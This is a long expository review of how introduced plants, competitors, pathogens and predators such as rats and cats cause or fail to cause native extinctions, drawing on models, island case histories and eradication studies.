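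Even in a uniform habitat, plants and animals that spread only short distances tend to form clumps. In a clump of natives, most individuals compete with their own species rather than with the invader. This delays the exclusion of weak competitors, and *Synthetic Ecosystems* notes that it can sometimes prevent exclusion altogether.

### How competitors can still win

A competitor can quickly exclude another species in a small, uniform habitat. *Ecological and evolutionary insights from species invasions* reports that communities seem full, if at all, only on very small scales, such as less than a square metre of grassland. In *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, researchers kept a highland fruit fly with a lowland competitor in laboratory cages, which are similarly small and uniform, and gradually raised the temperature. Their fitted model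 predicted that the lowland fly would exclude the highland one at about 26.7°C, which the cages reached in the eighth generation, but the highland fly disappeared after about six generations on average. The highland fly's advantage had depended on cool temperatures, so a warming climate could also destroy a refuge on a real mountain.

The speed of exclusion also depends heavily on how unequal the competitors are. *Analysis of a mechanistic model of corals in association with multiple symbionts* simulates two kinds of algae competing inside a coral. In the fastest case, the losing kind fell from 99% of the algae to 1% in 115 days. At light levels where neither kind had much advantage, the loser could persist for more than 20 years.

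*Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018) presents the most worrying model for natives in larger habitats. In the model, 20 plant species share many small sites. A better competitor takes over any site its seeds reach, but worse competitors survive because they spread faster and reach empty sites first. All 20 species persist because none can be best at both competing and spreading.

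People can break this trade-off. Catford and colleagues modelled an invader that ranked tenth as a competitor and received a permanent supply of seed from outside, such as from a neighbouring pasture or garden. Three, five or seven of the ten weaker competitors died out, depending on the size of the supply, while the nine stronger ones were unaffected. Lowering the invader's death rate had a similar effect, which matters because many alien plants leave their natural enemies behind. Catford and colleagues cite a survey of 473 European plant species growing wild in the United States, which carried on average 84% fewer kinds of fungi and 24% fewer kinds of virus there than in their native range.

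These simulated extinctions were local and slow, and Catford and colleagues stress that most introduced species never become dominant. If the supply of seed stopped, most of the declining natives could eventually recover. Natives and aliens may have coexisted after ancient migrations because the same trade-offs constrained them all. Under the model, that history is not a reason for optimism about modern introductions, because those trade-offs don't fully apply to a plant that people keep sowing and protect from disease.

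### When an infection dies out before its host

An infection that spreads only among natives resembles a specialist predator, because it runs short of hosts. The simplest model is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = bSI - gI = I(bS - g)$$

Here $S$ is the number of natives that can still catch the disease, $I$ is the number infected, $b$ is the transmission rate, and $g$ is the rate at which infected animals die or recover. The infection spreads only if $S$ is greater than $g/b$. On an island of fixed size, this threshold corresponds to a density below which the infection dies out.

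Epidemiologists express the same threshold through the basic reproduction number, $R_0$, which is the average number of new infections that one case causes when every other animal is susceptible. In this model, it equals $bS/g$ at the start of the outbreak. *Experimental evidence of a pathogen invasion threshold* explains that an infection can invade if $R_0$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If there are 1,000 natives, $b$ is 0.01 a year and infections last half a year on average, so that $g$ is 2, then the threshold is 200 natives and $R_0$ is 5. Even then, a single case might die or recover before infecting another animal. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* gives the chance that it starts an epidemic as $1 - 1/R_0$, which is 80% here.

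The threshold offers less protection than it seems to. When the epidemic has reduced the susceptible natives to 200, many others are still infected and continue to pass on the disease. If every infection is fatal and no young are born during the outbreak, the number of survivors satisfies

$$S = 1000\,e^{-(1000 - S)/200}$$

which gives about seven natives out of the original thousand. The infection does die out before its host, but only just.

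Still, *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, on the contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, reports no known case in which a disease confined to one host species had driven that species extinct. Usually another species, called a reservoir host, tolerated the infection. A reservoir host removes the protection of the threshold because it keeps spreading the disease after the vulnerable species has become rare.

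Suppose a reservoir infects each native at a rate $\lambda$ a year and infection is always fatal. When natives are rare, their growth per head is $r - \lambda$, the same expression as for the generalist predator with $\lambda$ in place of $aP$. With $r = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the natives would again disappear in about 12 years, or sooner if they also infected each other. The infection may disappear by chance in a small native population, but the reservoir can bring it back, as *Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats* describes. A competitor can also be the reservoir, as the grey squirrel is for a virus that kills red squirrels in Britain.

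*Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) describes how a pathogen stage that survives outside the host can have a similar effect. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome can live in the caves where bats hibernate, so a bat can catch it even if few other bats are left. In the model, $\lambda$ then depends on the amount of fungus in the cave. If the fungus could not multiply there, $\lambda$ would fall as the fungus died off, and the remaining bats might outlast it.

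The threshold also disappears if animals have about the same number of contacts however few remain. *Experimental investigation of alternative transmission functions* calls this frequency-dependent transmission and notes that modellers typically use it for infections spread by sex or by carriers such as mosquitoes. New infections then arise at the rate $bSI/N$, where $N$ is the total number of hosts and $b$ is now the rate of infectious contacts per head. Early in an outbreak, nearly every host is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the infection spreads if $b$ is greater than $g$, whatever the size of the population. Tasmanian devils spread their cancer by biting, often around mating, and a devil may still find mates in a small population.

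Real transmission seldom follows either rule exactly. Thresholds are also hard to measure in the wild because weather and animal behaviour change from year to year and nobody can repeat an outbreak. The models are more reliable for explaining how a disease could wipe out a species than for predicting whether a particular disease will.

### Chance in small populations

The equations treat population size as a continuous quantity, although animals come in whole numbers. Chance matters more as a population shrinks. If three birds remain, there is a one-in-four chance that all are the same sex.

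Badali and Zilman added random births and deaths to the competition model. They found that two large populations coexist for an extremely long time unless their niches are identical. With identical niches, neither species has an advantage, but their shares drift at random until one reaches zero. The average time to extinction then grows only in proportion to population size. If the niches differ at all, it grows exponentially with population size once the populations are large enough.

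Small populations don't get the same benefit. A rough approximation in their paper makes the time to extinction depend on the factor

$$e^{K(1-\alpha)/2(1+\alpha)}$$

for two equal competitors. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, this factor is more than 200 billion for a carrying capacity of 1,000, but less than 4 for a carrying capacity of 50. A difference in niche that protects a species across a whole island may do very little for it on a single hillside.

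These calculations include only chance in individual births and deaths. Storms, droughts and fires can kill many animals at once, so they threaten larger populations too. A competitor that confines a bird to one valley makes it vulnerable to such an event, even if the competitor could never have driven it out of that valley. If a hurricane then kills the last twenty birds, competition has contributed to the extinction.

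## Introduced plants and other competitors

Native species might survive introduced competitors indefinitely, or they might be dying out too slowly for anyone to have noticed. Oceanic islands, which have never been part of a continent, are a good place to test this because people have brought so many plants to them. Sax and Gaines calculated that the average ratio of naturalized to native plant species on these islands rose from 0.07 in 1860 to 1.07 in 2000. On an island with 1,000 native plant species, that would be about 70 naturalized species in 1860 and 1,070 in 2000, or roughly seven more every year. Very few native plant species died out in that time.

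### Whether islands can fill up

Sax and Gaines considered three forecasts. In the first, islands have no practical limit on plant species, so alien species keep accumulating and the natives survive. At the pace of 1860 to 2000, there would be three naturalized plant species for every two native ones by about 2060. The other two forecasts assume that an island eventually becomes saturated with species. In one, the resident plants use light, water and soil so completely that newcomers fail to establish, and the natives survive. In the other, newcomers keep establishing and each displaces a resident species, so native extinctions begin once the island is saturated.

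The steady rise in aliens fits the first forecast but doesn't rule out the other two. If the island with 1,000 natives had room for 2,500 plant species, the number of aliens could rise in a straight line until it reached 1,500, and only then would it become clear whether newcomers fail or natives disappear. The ratio of aliens to natives had been climbing steadily for well over a century and happened to be passing 1 in 2000, so the close match that year isn't a sign of a limit either. Even on a full island, newcomers could displace earlier aliens rather than natives.

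Species counts also don't show how rare each species is. A native reduced to 20 plants on a cliff adds as much to the total as an alien that covers the hillside below. Botanists need to record the stages of decline before extinction to find out whether natives are heading towards it.

### Six thresholds on the way to extinction

Paul Downey and David Richardson proposed six such stages in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*:

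1. Plants die faster than seedlings and arrivals from elsewhere replace them, so the population shrinks.
2. At least one population has no living plants left, but its seeds or dormant roots survive in the soil.
3. At least one population has lost its seeds and roots as well. Others survive elsewhere.
4. No living plants remain in any population, but some seeds survive in the soil.
5. The species has gone from the wild completely and survives only in gardens or seed stores.
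6. The last plant and the last seed have died.

They found abundant evidence that alien plants push natives past the first two thresholds and some evidence for the third. They found no conclusive case of alien plants alone causing the sixth, which is consistent with the extinction counts. Competition in the wild is also unlikely to push a species from the fifth threshold to the sixth, because the only survivors at that stage are in cultivation or storage.

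One of their clearest cases comes from New Zealand, where botanists returned to a site that the alien climber *Clematis vitalba* had been invading for 26 years. They could no longer find 24% of the native plant species. The losses included 37% of the herbaceous species but none of the tall trees, perhaps because a tall tree can outlive the early decades of an invasion even if its seedlings cannot grow. At least four threatened species had lost populations there.

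Red List assessors named a particular alien plant as a threat to 196 species, although they rated 64 of these only Near Threatened or Least Concern. Alien plants were among the main threats to 104 of the 196. The population was shrinking in 78 species, stable in 31 and growing in six, and assessors did not know or did not record the trend in the rest. For another 286 species, assessors blamed only "weeds" or something equally vague.

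These declines are real, but Downey and Richardson call the whole sequence a "trajectory", which implies that declining species are heading toward extinction, and many may never reach it. In the competition model, a native species can lose nearly half its population to an invader and then hold steady. It would cross the first threshold, and perhaps the second in its worst habitats, without getting any closer to the sixth.

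Whether an alien plant drives a native species extinct depends partly on the native's range. An alien is unlikely to reach every refuge of a widespread native, but it could easily cover the whole range of a species confined to one valley. Several aliens can also cover a range that none of them covers alone. In New South Wales, 88 native species each faced threats from more than one alien plant. They made up 43% of the natives for which assessors had identified the aliens responsible.

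On Mauritius, two native plants that botanists had presumed extinct, and had not recorded for more than 50 years, reappeared after people cleared the alien plants. Competition had not driven them extinct, but their return suggests that alien plants had suppressed them almost completely, and that without weeding the list of extinctions might be longer. Botanists may also list a plant as extinct while its seeds are still alive, since some seeds can survive in soil for more than 400 years.

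### How much competition reduces native plants

Competitors often reduce native plants without eliminating them. *Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale L. as a possible cause* describes two years of garden experiments with an American cocklebur and its declining Old World relative. The native plants grew less and ripened fewer fruits beside the American species, which makes competition a plausible cause of the decline. Garden experiments can't show how much of the decline in the wild is due to competition, especially as close relatives may also interbreed or disrupt each other's pollination.

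The same paper states that alien plants contributed to about 25% of plant extinctions. This is probably an error, because the figure matches the 25.5% that Blackburn and colleagues found for alien species of every kind, including plant-eating goats and rabbits.

Introduced plants may be unusually dangerous competitors for their close native relatives, because related plants tend to need the same things. Botany One's *Scientists find close relatives drive island plants extinct* (2023) describes an analysis by Pouteau and colleagues, who found that native plants with close alien relatives were more likely to be threatened with extinction. The pattern held on oceanic islands but not on continents or continental-shelf islands. The headline overstates the finding, because the analysis concerned extinction risk, not extinctions that had happened. Competition is also only one possible explanation,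 since related plants often share diseases and can hybridize.

Field surveys suggest that damage can stay slight until the invader becomes dense. In Australia, the number of native fern species began to fall once lantana covered about 30% of the ground. Herbs and vines tolerated much more lantana, and trees and shrubs showed no threshold. Downey and Richardson report that botanists later ranked 1,321 Australian plants at risk from lantana and put 275 in the group most likely to go extinct.

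In California, annual grasses and herbs from the Mediterranean now dominate nearly all of the original 9.2 million hectares of grassland. Many native species have disappeared from the fertile ground and survive on patches of serpentine, a poor soil that most of the introduced plants can't invade. But when Eric Seabloom and colleagues sowed native annuals among dense introduced plants, a single sowing increased the natives' numbers. The natives could still grow there, and were missing partly because too few of their seeds reached the fertile ground. Their future therefore depends on whether the surviving patches can keep supplying seed.

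### Why survivors may still be doomed

The main objection to treating these survivors as safe is extinction debt, which exists when past changes have made a species' extinction inevitable even though some of its members are still alive. Plants on scattered patches can be in this position because drought, fire or chance will eventually kill the population on each patch. The species lasts only if seeds from other patches recolonize empty ones quickly enough.

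A simple model makes this exact:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = cp(h - p) - ep$$

Here $p$ is the share of all patches that the native species occupies, $h$ is the share where it can still live, $c$ measures how readily seeds from one patch colonize another, and $e$ is the yearly chance that an occupied patch loses its population. The species persists only if $h$ is greater than $e/c$, and the share of patches it occupies then settles at $p = h - e/c$.

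Suppose $c$ is 0.05 and $e$ is 0.01, so that a patch loses its natives about once a century. Before any invasion, $h$ is 1 and natives occupy 80% of the patches. An invader then takes over 70% of the patches, which leaves natives on 24%. If seeds travel as easily as before, the natives decline further but settle at 10% of the patches. If the invader also cuts $c$ by nine-tenths, the natives die out, but very slowly. Half of the remaining populations are gone after about 75 years, and 99% are gone after more than 500.

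A botanist surveying the patches 50 years after the invasion would find natives on about 18% of them in the first case and 15% in the second. The botanist could easily miss that difference, even though only one of the two species will survive.

In *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, Gilbert and Levine (2013) investigated whether this was happening on a Californian reserve where most of the remaining native plants grow in poor patches surrounded by European grasses. They used field experiments and measurements to estimate how the plants reproduced and spread. They then put these estimates into a more detailed patch model, which accounts for the habitat's layout, to find out whether each network of patches could sustain a species.

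*Plant invasions and extinction debts* concluded that introduced grasses had greatly reduced native plants' chances of long-term survival, for two reasons. The remaining native patches were smaller, so they produced less seed and lost their populations more often. The ground between patches had also become harder for native plants to cross. Even where the paper's model predicted certain extinction, it could take hundreds of years.

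In an earlier version of the work, *Transforming Landscapes*, Gilbert and Levine (2010) estimated that the invasion had cut colonization by up to 90% for some species. Natives had once grown between the good patches, where they needed seed from outside to persist. They still produced some seed there, which helped the species cross the gaps, but the grasses removed most of these plants. The best habitat produced up to three times as much seed as the worst, and it was also the most heavily invaded.

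The illustrative model above uses the same 90% reduction. With $c$ at 0.005, the natives would need $h$ to be above 2, which is impossible, so even giving back every patch would not save them unless seeds could move between patches again. In the University of Toronto's release, *Invading species can extinguish native plants despite recent reports* (2013), Gilbert suggested that people could create new patches, too poor for the invaders, as bridges between the old ones.

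That release also said that invading plants "will likely eliminate native plants growing in the wild", a much stronger claim than the study supports. Gilbert and Levine modelled one landscape and did not observe an extinction. Their work shows that survival for a century or two is weak evidence of safety, but a plant that dies out on one reserve may still live elsewhere.

The harm an invader does also depends on how it takes habitat. Walker and Gilbert (2022) compared habitat destruction, which removes some patches entirely, with degradation, which makes habitat worse without removing it. When losses were small, degradation caused faster declines and was especially harmful to rare species. Beyond a threshold, destruction became worse, and this threshold was sharpest for species that disperse poorly. An invader that thins out natives across their whole range affects them much as degradation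 does, so it might endanger a rare plant long before it has taken over much ground.

### How to tell a debt from coexistence

The extinction debt hypothesis is hard to test because its proponents can always say that the extinctions will come later. Figueiredo (2019) reviewed studies of debts from many causes and found that species had persisted for between 5 and 570 years after the original change, with some projections running to 1,000. Estimates of the share of species affected ranged from 9% to 90%. Alien plants may also take a long time to start doing harm. *The impacts of biological invasions* cites an analysis of 197 non-native plants, which took between 3 and 140 years to become markedly invasive. A plant that arrived on an island in 1900 might only now be starting to compete seriously with native plants.

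If the size and connections of the old habitat predict the number of plant species better than those of the present one, some of the species are probably left over from when the habitat was larger or better connected. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* applied this test to 147 remnants of European grassland. It found signs of this extinction debt among long-lived specialist plants but none among short-lived butterflies over about 40 years. Farming or its abandonment, rather than alien plants, had broken up the grassland, but the result confirms that plants can outlast the conditions that supported them.

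Botanists can also test whether plants can replace themselves where they now grow. *Sink populations decouple species occupancy and persistence across a productivity gradient* compared where four annual plants occurred in a Californian serpentine grassland with how well transplants persisted there, both with and without much competition from neighbours. Some populations were sinks, meaning they would disappear without seed from outside. Finding a native among aliens therefore doesn't prove that the two can coexist there. Natives that increase from low numbers without outside seed would be evidence of coexistence, as would enough movement between patches to make up for local losses.

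Time since invasion provides a more direct test. Native species that have reached a balance with an invader should stop declining, while those in extinction debt should continue to decline. *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (Thakur, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combined 2,223 results from 775 studies and found that invasive plants consistently reduced native plant diversity. This loss grows with time, whereas some effects on soil fade, according to the University of Bern's *Global study reveals tempo of invasive species‘ impacts* (2025).

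This is the best recent evidence against the idea that natives quickly reach a safe balance with invaders. But these studies mostly measure native diversity inside plots, and a species can disappear from every invaded plot while surviving on a cliff nearby. Older invasions may also differ from newer ones in other ways, such as where they began.

Studies of single groups of plants have found similar effects. *Nonnative tree invaders lead to declines in native tree species richness* (Liu, Scheiner and colleagues, 2025) used more than five million tree measurements made in the eastern United States between 1995 and 2023, a period shorter than the lifespan of many trees. It linked invading trees to falling numbers of native tree species in forest communities. In *Vegetative growth drives the negative effects of an invasive species*, native diversity fell with time since the arrival of smooth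 brome, a pasture grass, because its dead leaves piled up. This buildup is partly a change to the habitat, so the continuing decline can't all count as competition for resources.

Islands invaded long ago could provide a stricter test. *Long-term trajectories of non-native vegetation on islands* (2023) used fossil pollen to trace plants on 29 islands over 5,000 years and found that non-native plants had increased within the last 1,000 years. Some native plants have therefore lived with introduced ones for centuries longer than written records suggest. But written records would also miss early losses, and pollen often can't distinguish closely related species.

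The debt objection is right that the short list of plant extinctions is a poor forecast, but it does not show that most island natives are doomed. According to *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander*, debts are most likely in rare, long-lived species that colonize slowly and need one kind of habitat in a small area, especially after recent, widespread habitat destruction. That describes many island endemics but few common plants with large ranges.

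### Animals that compete with animals

Downey and Richardson consider it misleading to compare plant extinctions with animal ones, because predators search for their prey and kill it quickly, while plants die slowly and leave seeds. Their objection weakens comparisons between rats and weeds, but comparing predation with competition is still useful if all the species are animals. Four cases provide some of the strongest evidence that introduced competitors can endanger native animals.

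The common house gecko, from Asia, has spread through the Mascarene Islands in the Indian Ocean, where it may have displaced the native night geckos. Nik Cole, Carl Jones and Stephen Harris reported in 2005 that house geckos in experimental enclosures drove night geckos away from their hiding places. This interference competition probably made the natives easier for introduced predators to catch. Three species of night gecko disappeared from the main island of Mauritius but survive on islets around it. A fourth, on Réunion, is extinct, but biologists know it only from bones and can't establish whether house geckos, rats or cats were responsible.

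Argentine ants have replaced most native ants in parts of coastal California. In the 1990s, Kathleen Human and Deborah Gordon found that Argentine ants reached food sooner than native ants, brought more workers to it and drove rivals off. They also raid the nests of some native ants and kill the occupants. The known losses are local, and some native ants persist in invaded areas, including a species that is active in winter, when Argentine ants are sluggish. The coast horned lizard also suffers because it eats the native ants that disappear.

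Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes in the 1980s. They eat the same plankton as native mussels and settle on the natives' shells in such numbers that the natives can't feed, move or close properly. Native mussels almost disappeared from large parts of Lake Erie and Lake St. Clair. In 1998, Anthony Ricciardi and two colleagues predicted that the invasion would increase the regional extinction rate of North American freshwater mussels tenfold.

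Evidence from the Hudson River gives some reason to doubt the worst forecasts. David Strayer and Heather Malcom found that native mussels there declined steeply after zebra mussels arrived in 1991, but native populations stabilized or partly recovered from about 2000. Natives have also survived in some marshes and river deltas around the Great Lakes. Pollution and dams had already endangered many of these species, so even if one went extinct globally, it would be hard to attribute the loss to zebra mussels alone.

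The best experimental evidence comes from the northern spotted owl of western North America. Barred owls spread from the east during the twentieth century, possibly helped by the trees that settlers planted on the Great Plains, so it is debatable whether they count as introduced. They are larger than spotted owls, eat a wider range of prey and take over their territories. David Wiens of the US Geological Survey and his colleagues shot barred owls in parts of five study areas and left them alone in other parts. They reported in 2021 that spotted owl populations declined by about 0.2% a year where barred owls had been removed and by about 12% a year where they remained.

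The study compared similar forests with and without barred owl removal, so habitat loss cannot explain that difference, although logging had already made spotted owls scarce. Barred owls sometimes interbreed with spotted owls and occasionally kill them, but competition for territory and food appears to cause most of the harm. In August 2024, the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years, and in October 2025 the Senate rejected an attempt to cancel it. The northern spotted owl has almost disappeared from Canada but survives in the United States. Because it is a subspecies, its extinction would still leave other spotted owls in California, the Southwest and Mexico.

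## Rats and cats on islands: historical records and removals

David Wiens and his colleagues removed barred owls and watched the spotted owls to measure the harm that barred owls do. Such tests are rare for competing animals, but conservationists have removed rats and cats from hundreds of islands. Those removals, and dated accounts of rats and cats arriving, are more direct evidence than the causes assessors enter in the Red List.

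### Totals for each predator

Doherty and colleagues linked introduced rodents to more extinctions than cats. Scientific American's *The World's Worst Invasive Predators are Cats, Rats, Pigs and...Hedgehogs?* breaks their totals down by group:

| Predator | Birds | Mammals | Reptiles | Total | Share of recent extinctions in these groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents | 52 | 21 | 2 | 75 | 30% |
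| Cats | 40 | 21 | 2 | 63 | 26% |

Adding the two totals would count some species twice. Rats and cats both preyed on the Bonin wood pigeon of Japan, for instance. American Bird Conservancy's *Invasive Mammals Are Pushing Native Birds to the Brink* (2016) quotes the original paper as giving 44% for cats and rodents together, which is about 108 species. The two totals sum to 138, so roughly 30 species are on both lists. Other predators also affected some of the same species. Ship rats first harmed the Puerto Rican hutia, a large native rodent, and introduced mongooses then wiped it out.

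The study did not separate the five species in its rodent total, which include the house mouse. Doherty and colleagues also warned that they had based most of their judgements on observation rather than experiment. Wallach and Lundgren quote this warning in their critique of the case against foxes and cats in Australia.

### How rats and cats kill

Rats mainly eat eggs and chicks, though they also kill small adult birds, bats and lizards. Ship (black) rats climb well and can reach nests in trees and tree holes. Norway (brown) rats are heavier and climb less, so they are most dangerous to birds that nest on the ground or in burrows. Pacific rats, the smallest of the three, can also climb, but they struggle with large eggs and mostly harm small seabirds, lizards and large insects.

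All three species also eat seeds, fruit, seedlings and snails, so they don't starve when birds become scarce. House mice can also be dangerous, and people have recorded them eating live albatross chicks.

The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction* ranks ship rats first by number of species threatened, followed by Norway rats and then Pacific rats. This order may understate the harm that Pacific rats did, because Polynesian voyagers took them to many islands before 1500, and the Red List counts only extinctions since then.

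Cats eat only animals, but of many kinds, and they kill adult birds as well as chicks. Many seabirds leave their islands for months after breeding, and cats can live on mice, rats, lizards, land birds or introduced rabbits until the seabirds return. Cats also harm birds without catching them. According to *Cat Gets Its Tern*, a paper on cats at a seabird colony, birds may leave their nests while a cat is nearby, and in extreme cases they abandon their eggs and chicks.

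The age of the victims affects how fast a colony shrinks. Suppose that 5% of a seabird's adults normally die each year and that just enough young birds replace them. If rats eat every egg and chick, the number of adults falls by 5% a year once the last young birds have joined the colony, and halves in about 14 years. A colony of long-lived adults can therefore look healthy for years after it has stopped producing young. If cats instead kill an extra 10% of the adults each year but leave the nests alone, the number of adults halves in about seven years.

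### Ship rats on Big South Cape Island

Big South Cape, also called Taukihepa, is a 1,040-hectare island 1.5 km off Stewart Island in the far south of New Zealand. In the early 1960s it was the last refuge of several native animals. Māori families visited for six to eight weeks each autumn to harvest young sooty shearwaters, known as muttonbirds, as they had for several hundred years.

*The legacy of Big South Cape* (Bell, Bell and Merton, 2016) gives the fullest account. Brian Bell and Don Merton surveyed the island for New Zealand's Wildlife Service in April 1961 and found no rats. In May 1963, a muttonbirder noticed gnawed potatoes in his hut. Early in 1964, families reported that rats had eaten their stores and stripped the wallpaper as high as they could reach, apparently for the paste.

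When Bell returned that April, most of the birds had gone from the northern half of the island. By August and September, most of the island was silent. The robins and fernbirds had disappeared, and saddlebacks and bellbirds survived only at the southern end. The rats had eaten some plants down to the base, and the team could find no seeds or seedlings in the forest.

Officials disagreed about whether to act. Sir Robert Falla, who chaired the Nature Conservation Council, preferred to monitor the island because he expected the birds and rats to reach a balance. The Wildlife Service decided to move as many birds as it could to nearby rat-free islands.

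- **South Island saddleback:** the team moved 36 birds to two islands in 1964, and the species survived.
- **Stewart Island snipe:** the team caught three. One escaped, and the other two, both males, died in captivity.
- **Stead's bush wren:** the team caught nine. Three died in captivity, and the other six went to Kaimohu Island, where they failed to establish a lasting population.
- **Greater short-tailed bat:** nobody tried to move any, because zoologists did not yet recognise it as a separate species. The last official sighting dates from 1965.

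The last bush wrens of any kind were seen on Kaimohu in 1972. Bell and colleagues report one bird, while the British Ornithologists' Union reports two that year and none in 1977. A caption in Papers Past (1996), an online archive of New Zealand publications, also lists a flightless weevil among the extinctions.

Nobody knows exactly when or how the rats arrived. The caption dates their arrival to around 1962, and Bell and colleagues suspect they came on a fishing boat in or shortly before 1963. *Where did the rats of Big South Cape Island come from?* compares DNA from the island's rats with DNA from possible sources. The results rule out Stewart Island, the nearest large island, and show that the ports on New Zealand's south coast are unlikely sources.

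The date matters because a visitor trapped one rat on the island in January 1955. Falla later suggested that rats had been present since then and that their numbers had stayed low before exploding. If so, birds and rats had lived together for almost a decade, and something other than the rats' arrival might have ended that coexistence. Bell and colleagues reply that visits in 1956 and 1961 found no rats, and that the 1956 visitor had trapped Pacific rats on a neighbouring island, so he would probably have noticed any on Big South Cape. A short visit can miss a few rats, but it is harder to explain how a population that could ruin the island in a year stayed hidden for so long.

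The two men central to the rescue also wrote most of its history, and they already suspected rats. In Papers Past's *The Legacy of Big South Cape Island*, Merton recalls that the invasion "clinched our arguments" against scientists who blamed habitat destruction. However, muttonbirders had reported the rat plague before either man saw it, and the birds disappeared while most of their forest was still standing.

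The rats' role in the loss of the snipe is less clear than in the loss of the wren. The weka, a large flightless rail and another introduced predator, had confined the snipe to the top of the island since the 1920s, and the snipe was already scarce when the rats arrived. Rats had eaten so many of the island's insects that rescuers struggled to feed the captive wrens, so competition for food may also have contributed to the other losses.

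### Cats and the Stephens Island wren

The Stephens Island wren, or Lyall's wren, was a small flightless songbird. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Moral Cost of Cats* repeats a popular story that a lighthouse keeper's cat called Tibbles discovered the species and killed every member of it. Stephens Island is in Cook Strait, between New Zealand's two main islands, not south of the country as the article says.

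Many cats helped wipe out Lyall's wren on Stephens Island over several years. New Zealand Birds Online's *Lyall's Wren* records that a construction worker saw "two kinds of wrens" there in 1892, along with many other birds. Some time after January 1894, a cat began to bring in small birds. David Lyall, an assistant lighthouse keeper, may have been the only person to identify a live Lyall's wren.

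Galbreath and Brown (2004), in *The tale of the lighthouse-keeper's cat*, traced the surviving specimens. A cat apparently brought in ten wrens in 1894. Collectors obtained another two to four in 1895, and two or three more after that, possibly as late as 1899. One cat cannot have killed the whole species in 1894, because collectors were still obtaining fresh specimens the following year.

Cats had become established on the island by then. They multiplied quickly and exterminated several other species before people eliminated the cats. Galbreath and Brown conclude that cats were probably the main cause of the wren's extinction. The cause is uncertain because nobody counted the wrens before or after the cats arrived, and the evidence consists mainly of about 15 dead birds and some letters.

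Cats killed only the last population of the wrens. According to New Zealand Birds Online, Pacific rats had probably wiped out vast numbers of them on the two main islands before Europeans arrived. An assessor who lists only cats as the cause of the extinction would omit the predator that probably eliminated the species from most of its range.

### Comparisons across many islands

Losses on any one island could have had an unnoticed local cause, so ecologists have also compared many islands. In 2004, Tim Blackburn and colleagues examined bird losses on 220 oceanic islands. Birds were more likely to have disappeared from islands where more species of predatory mammal had become established after European colonization. This link was stronger for birds that lived nowhere else.

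The proportion of surviving bird species under threat did not rise with the number of predator species. Blackburn and colleagues, and later Szabo and colleagues, suggested that the most vulnerable birds had already disappeared. Islands with more predator species may also have had more settlers, livestock and cleared land, so the comparison can't prove that the predators caused the losses.

McCreless, Huff and colleagues (2016), in *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, included more groups of animals and tried to allow for some of these differences. Their data covered 2,656 populations of 1,257 extinct or highly threatened vertebrate species on 1,024 islands. About a quarter of the populations had disappeared since 1500.

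In the model, rats on islands without people raised the predicted risk most for amphibians, reptiles, flying birds and flightless mammals, while cats greatly raised it for flightless birds. Rats were more dangerous on small islands, perhaps because larger islands have more places for prey to hide or native predators that limit the rats. Goats and rabbits, which harm native animals mainly by eating plants, were not among the most important predictors worldwide. This supports the view that predators cause more extinctions than competitors, although the data excluded native plants and invertebrates, which goats and rabbits may harm most.

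The model predicted that 896 of 1,998 surviving populations would disappear without further conservation work. Removing the relevant mammals from every island would prevent 669 of those losses, or 75%. But some of the predictions are probably false alarms. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the model's accuracy, the prediction falls to at least 475 losses, and removal would prevent 194 of them, or 41%.

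The range from 41% to 75% therefore reflects uncertainty about which populations are in danger. It doesn't account for the possibility that the mammals aren't the cause, because the model assumes that an island cleared of rats becomes as safe as a similar island without them. The model was also only moderately accurate. In tests on data not used to fit it, it assigned a higher risk to a population that had disappeared than to one that had survived about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

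### What happened after people removed them

Removals test whether native species recover once the predators have gone. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. More than half of the attempts targeted rats, usually with poison. The success rate was 88% for rat removals and 87% for cat removals, excluding unfinished attempts and islands that the animals later reinvaded.

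Rats reinvaded after 135 removal attempts and cats after five. Fewster and colleagues note in *DNA profiling* that ship rats and Norway rats can swim hundreds of metres or travel on boats.

Native animals usually benefited from the removal of introduced mammals. In 2016, Holly Jones and colleagues reviewed 251 eradications on 181 islands and found that 596 populations of 236 native species had benefited, while eight populations had suffered. Some failures may be missing from the review, since people are more likely to monitor and publish a recovery than a lack of change.

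Seabirds provide a better test of predation because most feed at sea, where rats and cats can't take their food, so relief from competition for food is unlikely to explain their recovery. Michael Brooke and colleagues reported in 2018 that 151 of 181 seabird populations were growing after successful eradications and 23 were shrinking. The median growth rate was about 12% a year. Many seabirds can't breed that fast, so birds probably also moved in from other colonies.

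Removing rats from Big South Cape had more mixed results. After an aerial drop of poison bait in 2006, officials declared the island free of rats in 2009. Eighty saddlebacks were reintroduced in 2011 and 2012. Land birds, reptiles, invertebrates and vegetation all increased. But monitoring up to 2013 found no apparent increase in the density of sooty shearwater burrows, either on islands cleared of rats or on islands that had never had them. Bell and colleagues infer that rats are only one of several causes of the shearwaters' wider decline.

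*Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals* combines 247 population trends from 32 mainland forest sites, where mammal control ranged from none to complete eradication inside fences. Endemic birds weighing at least 20 g responded positively to control in 61 of 77 cases, compared with 31 of 78 for lighter birds. Most projects targeted possums and stoats as well as rats, so the results can't show how much of the benefit came from removing rats.

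Two small native bird species and four recent arrivals usually changed little or declined slightly, possibly because larger native birds recovered and competed with them. The larger birds had been declining under predation, while the smaller ones remained common despite any such competition.

Removing only one predator can help another. On Little Barrier Island, in northern New Zealand, conservationists eliminated cats in 1980 but left the Pacific rats, which the cats had hunted. Matt Rayner and colleagues found that Cook's petrels then raised fewer chicks. Their breeding improved after people removed the rats in 2004. The petrels may still have benefited from the removal of the cats, since cats kill adults, which can breed for many years.

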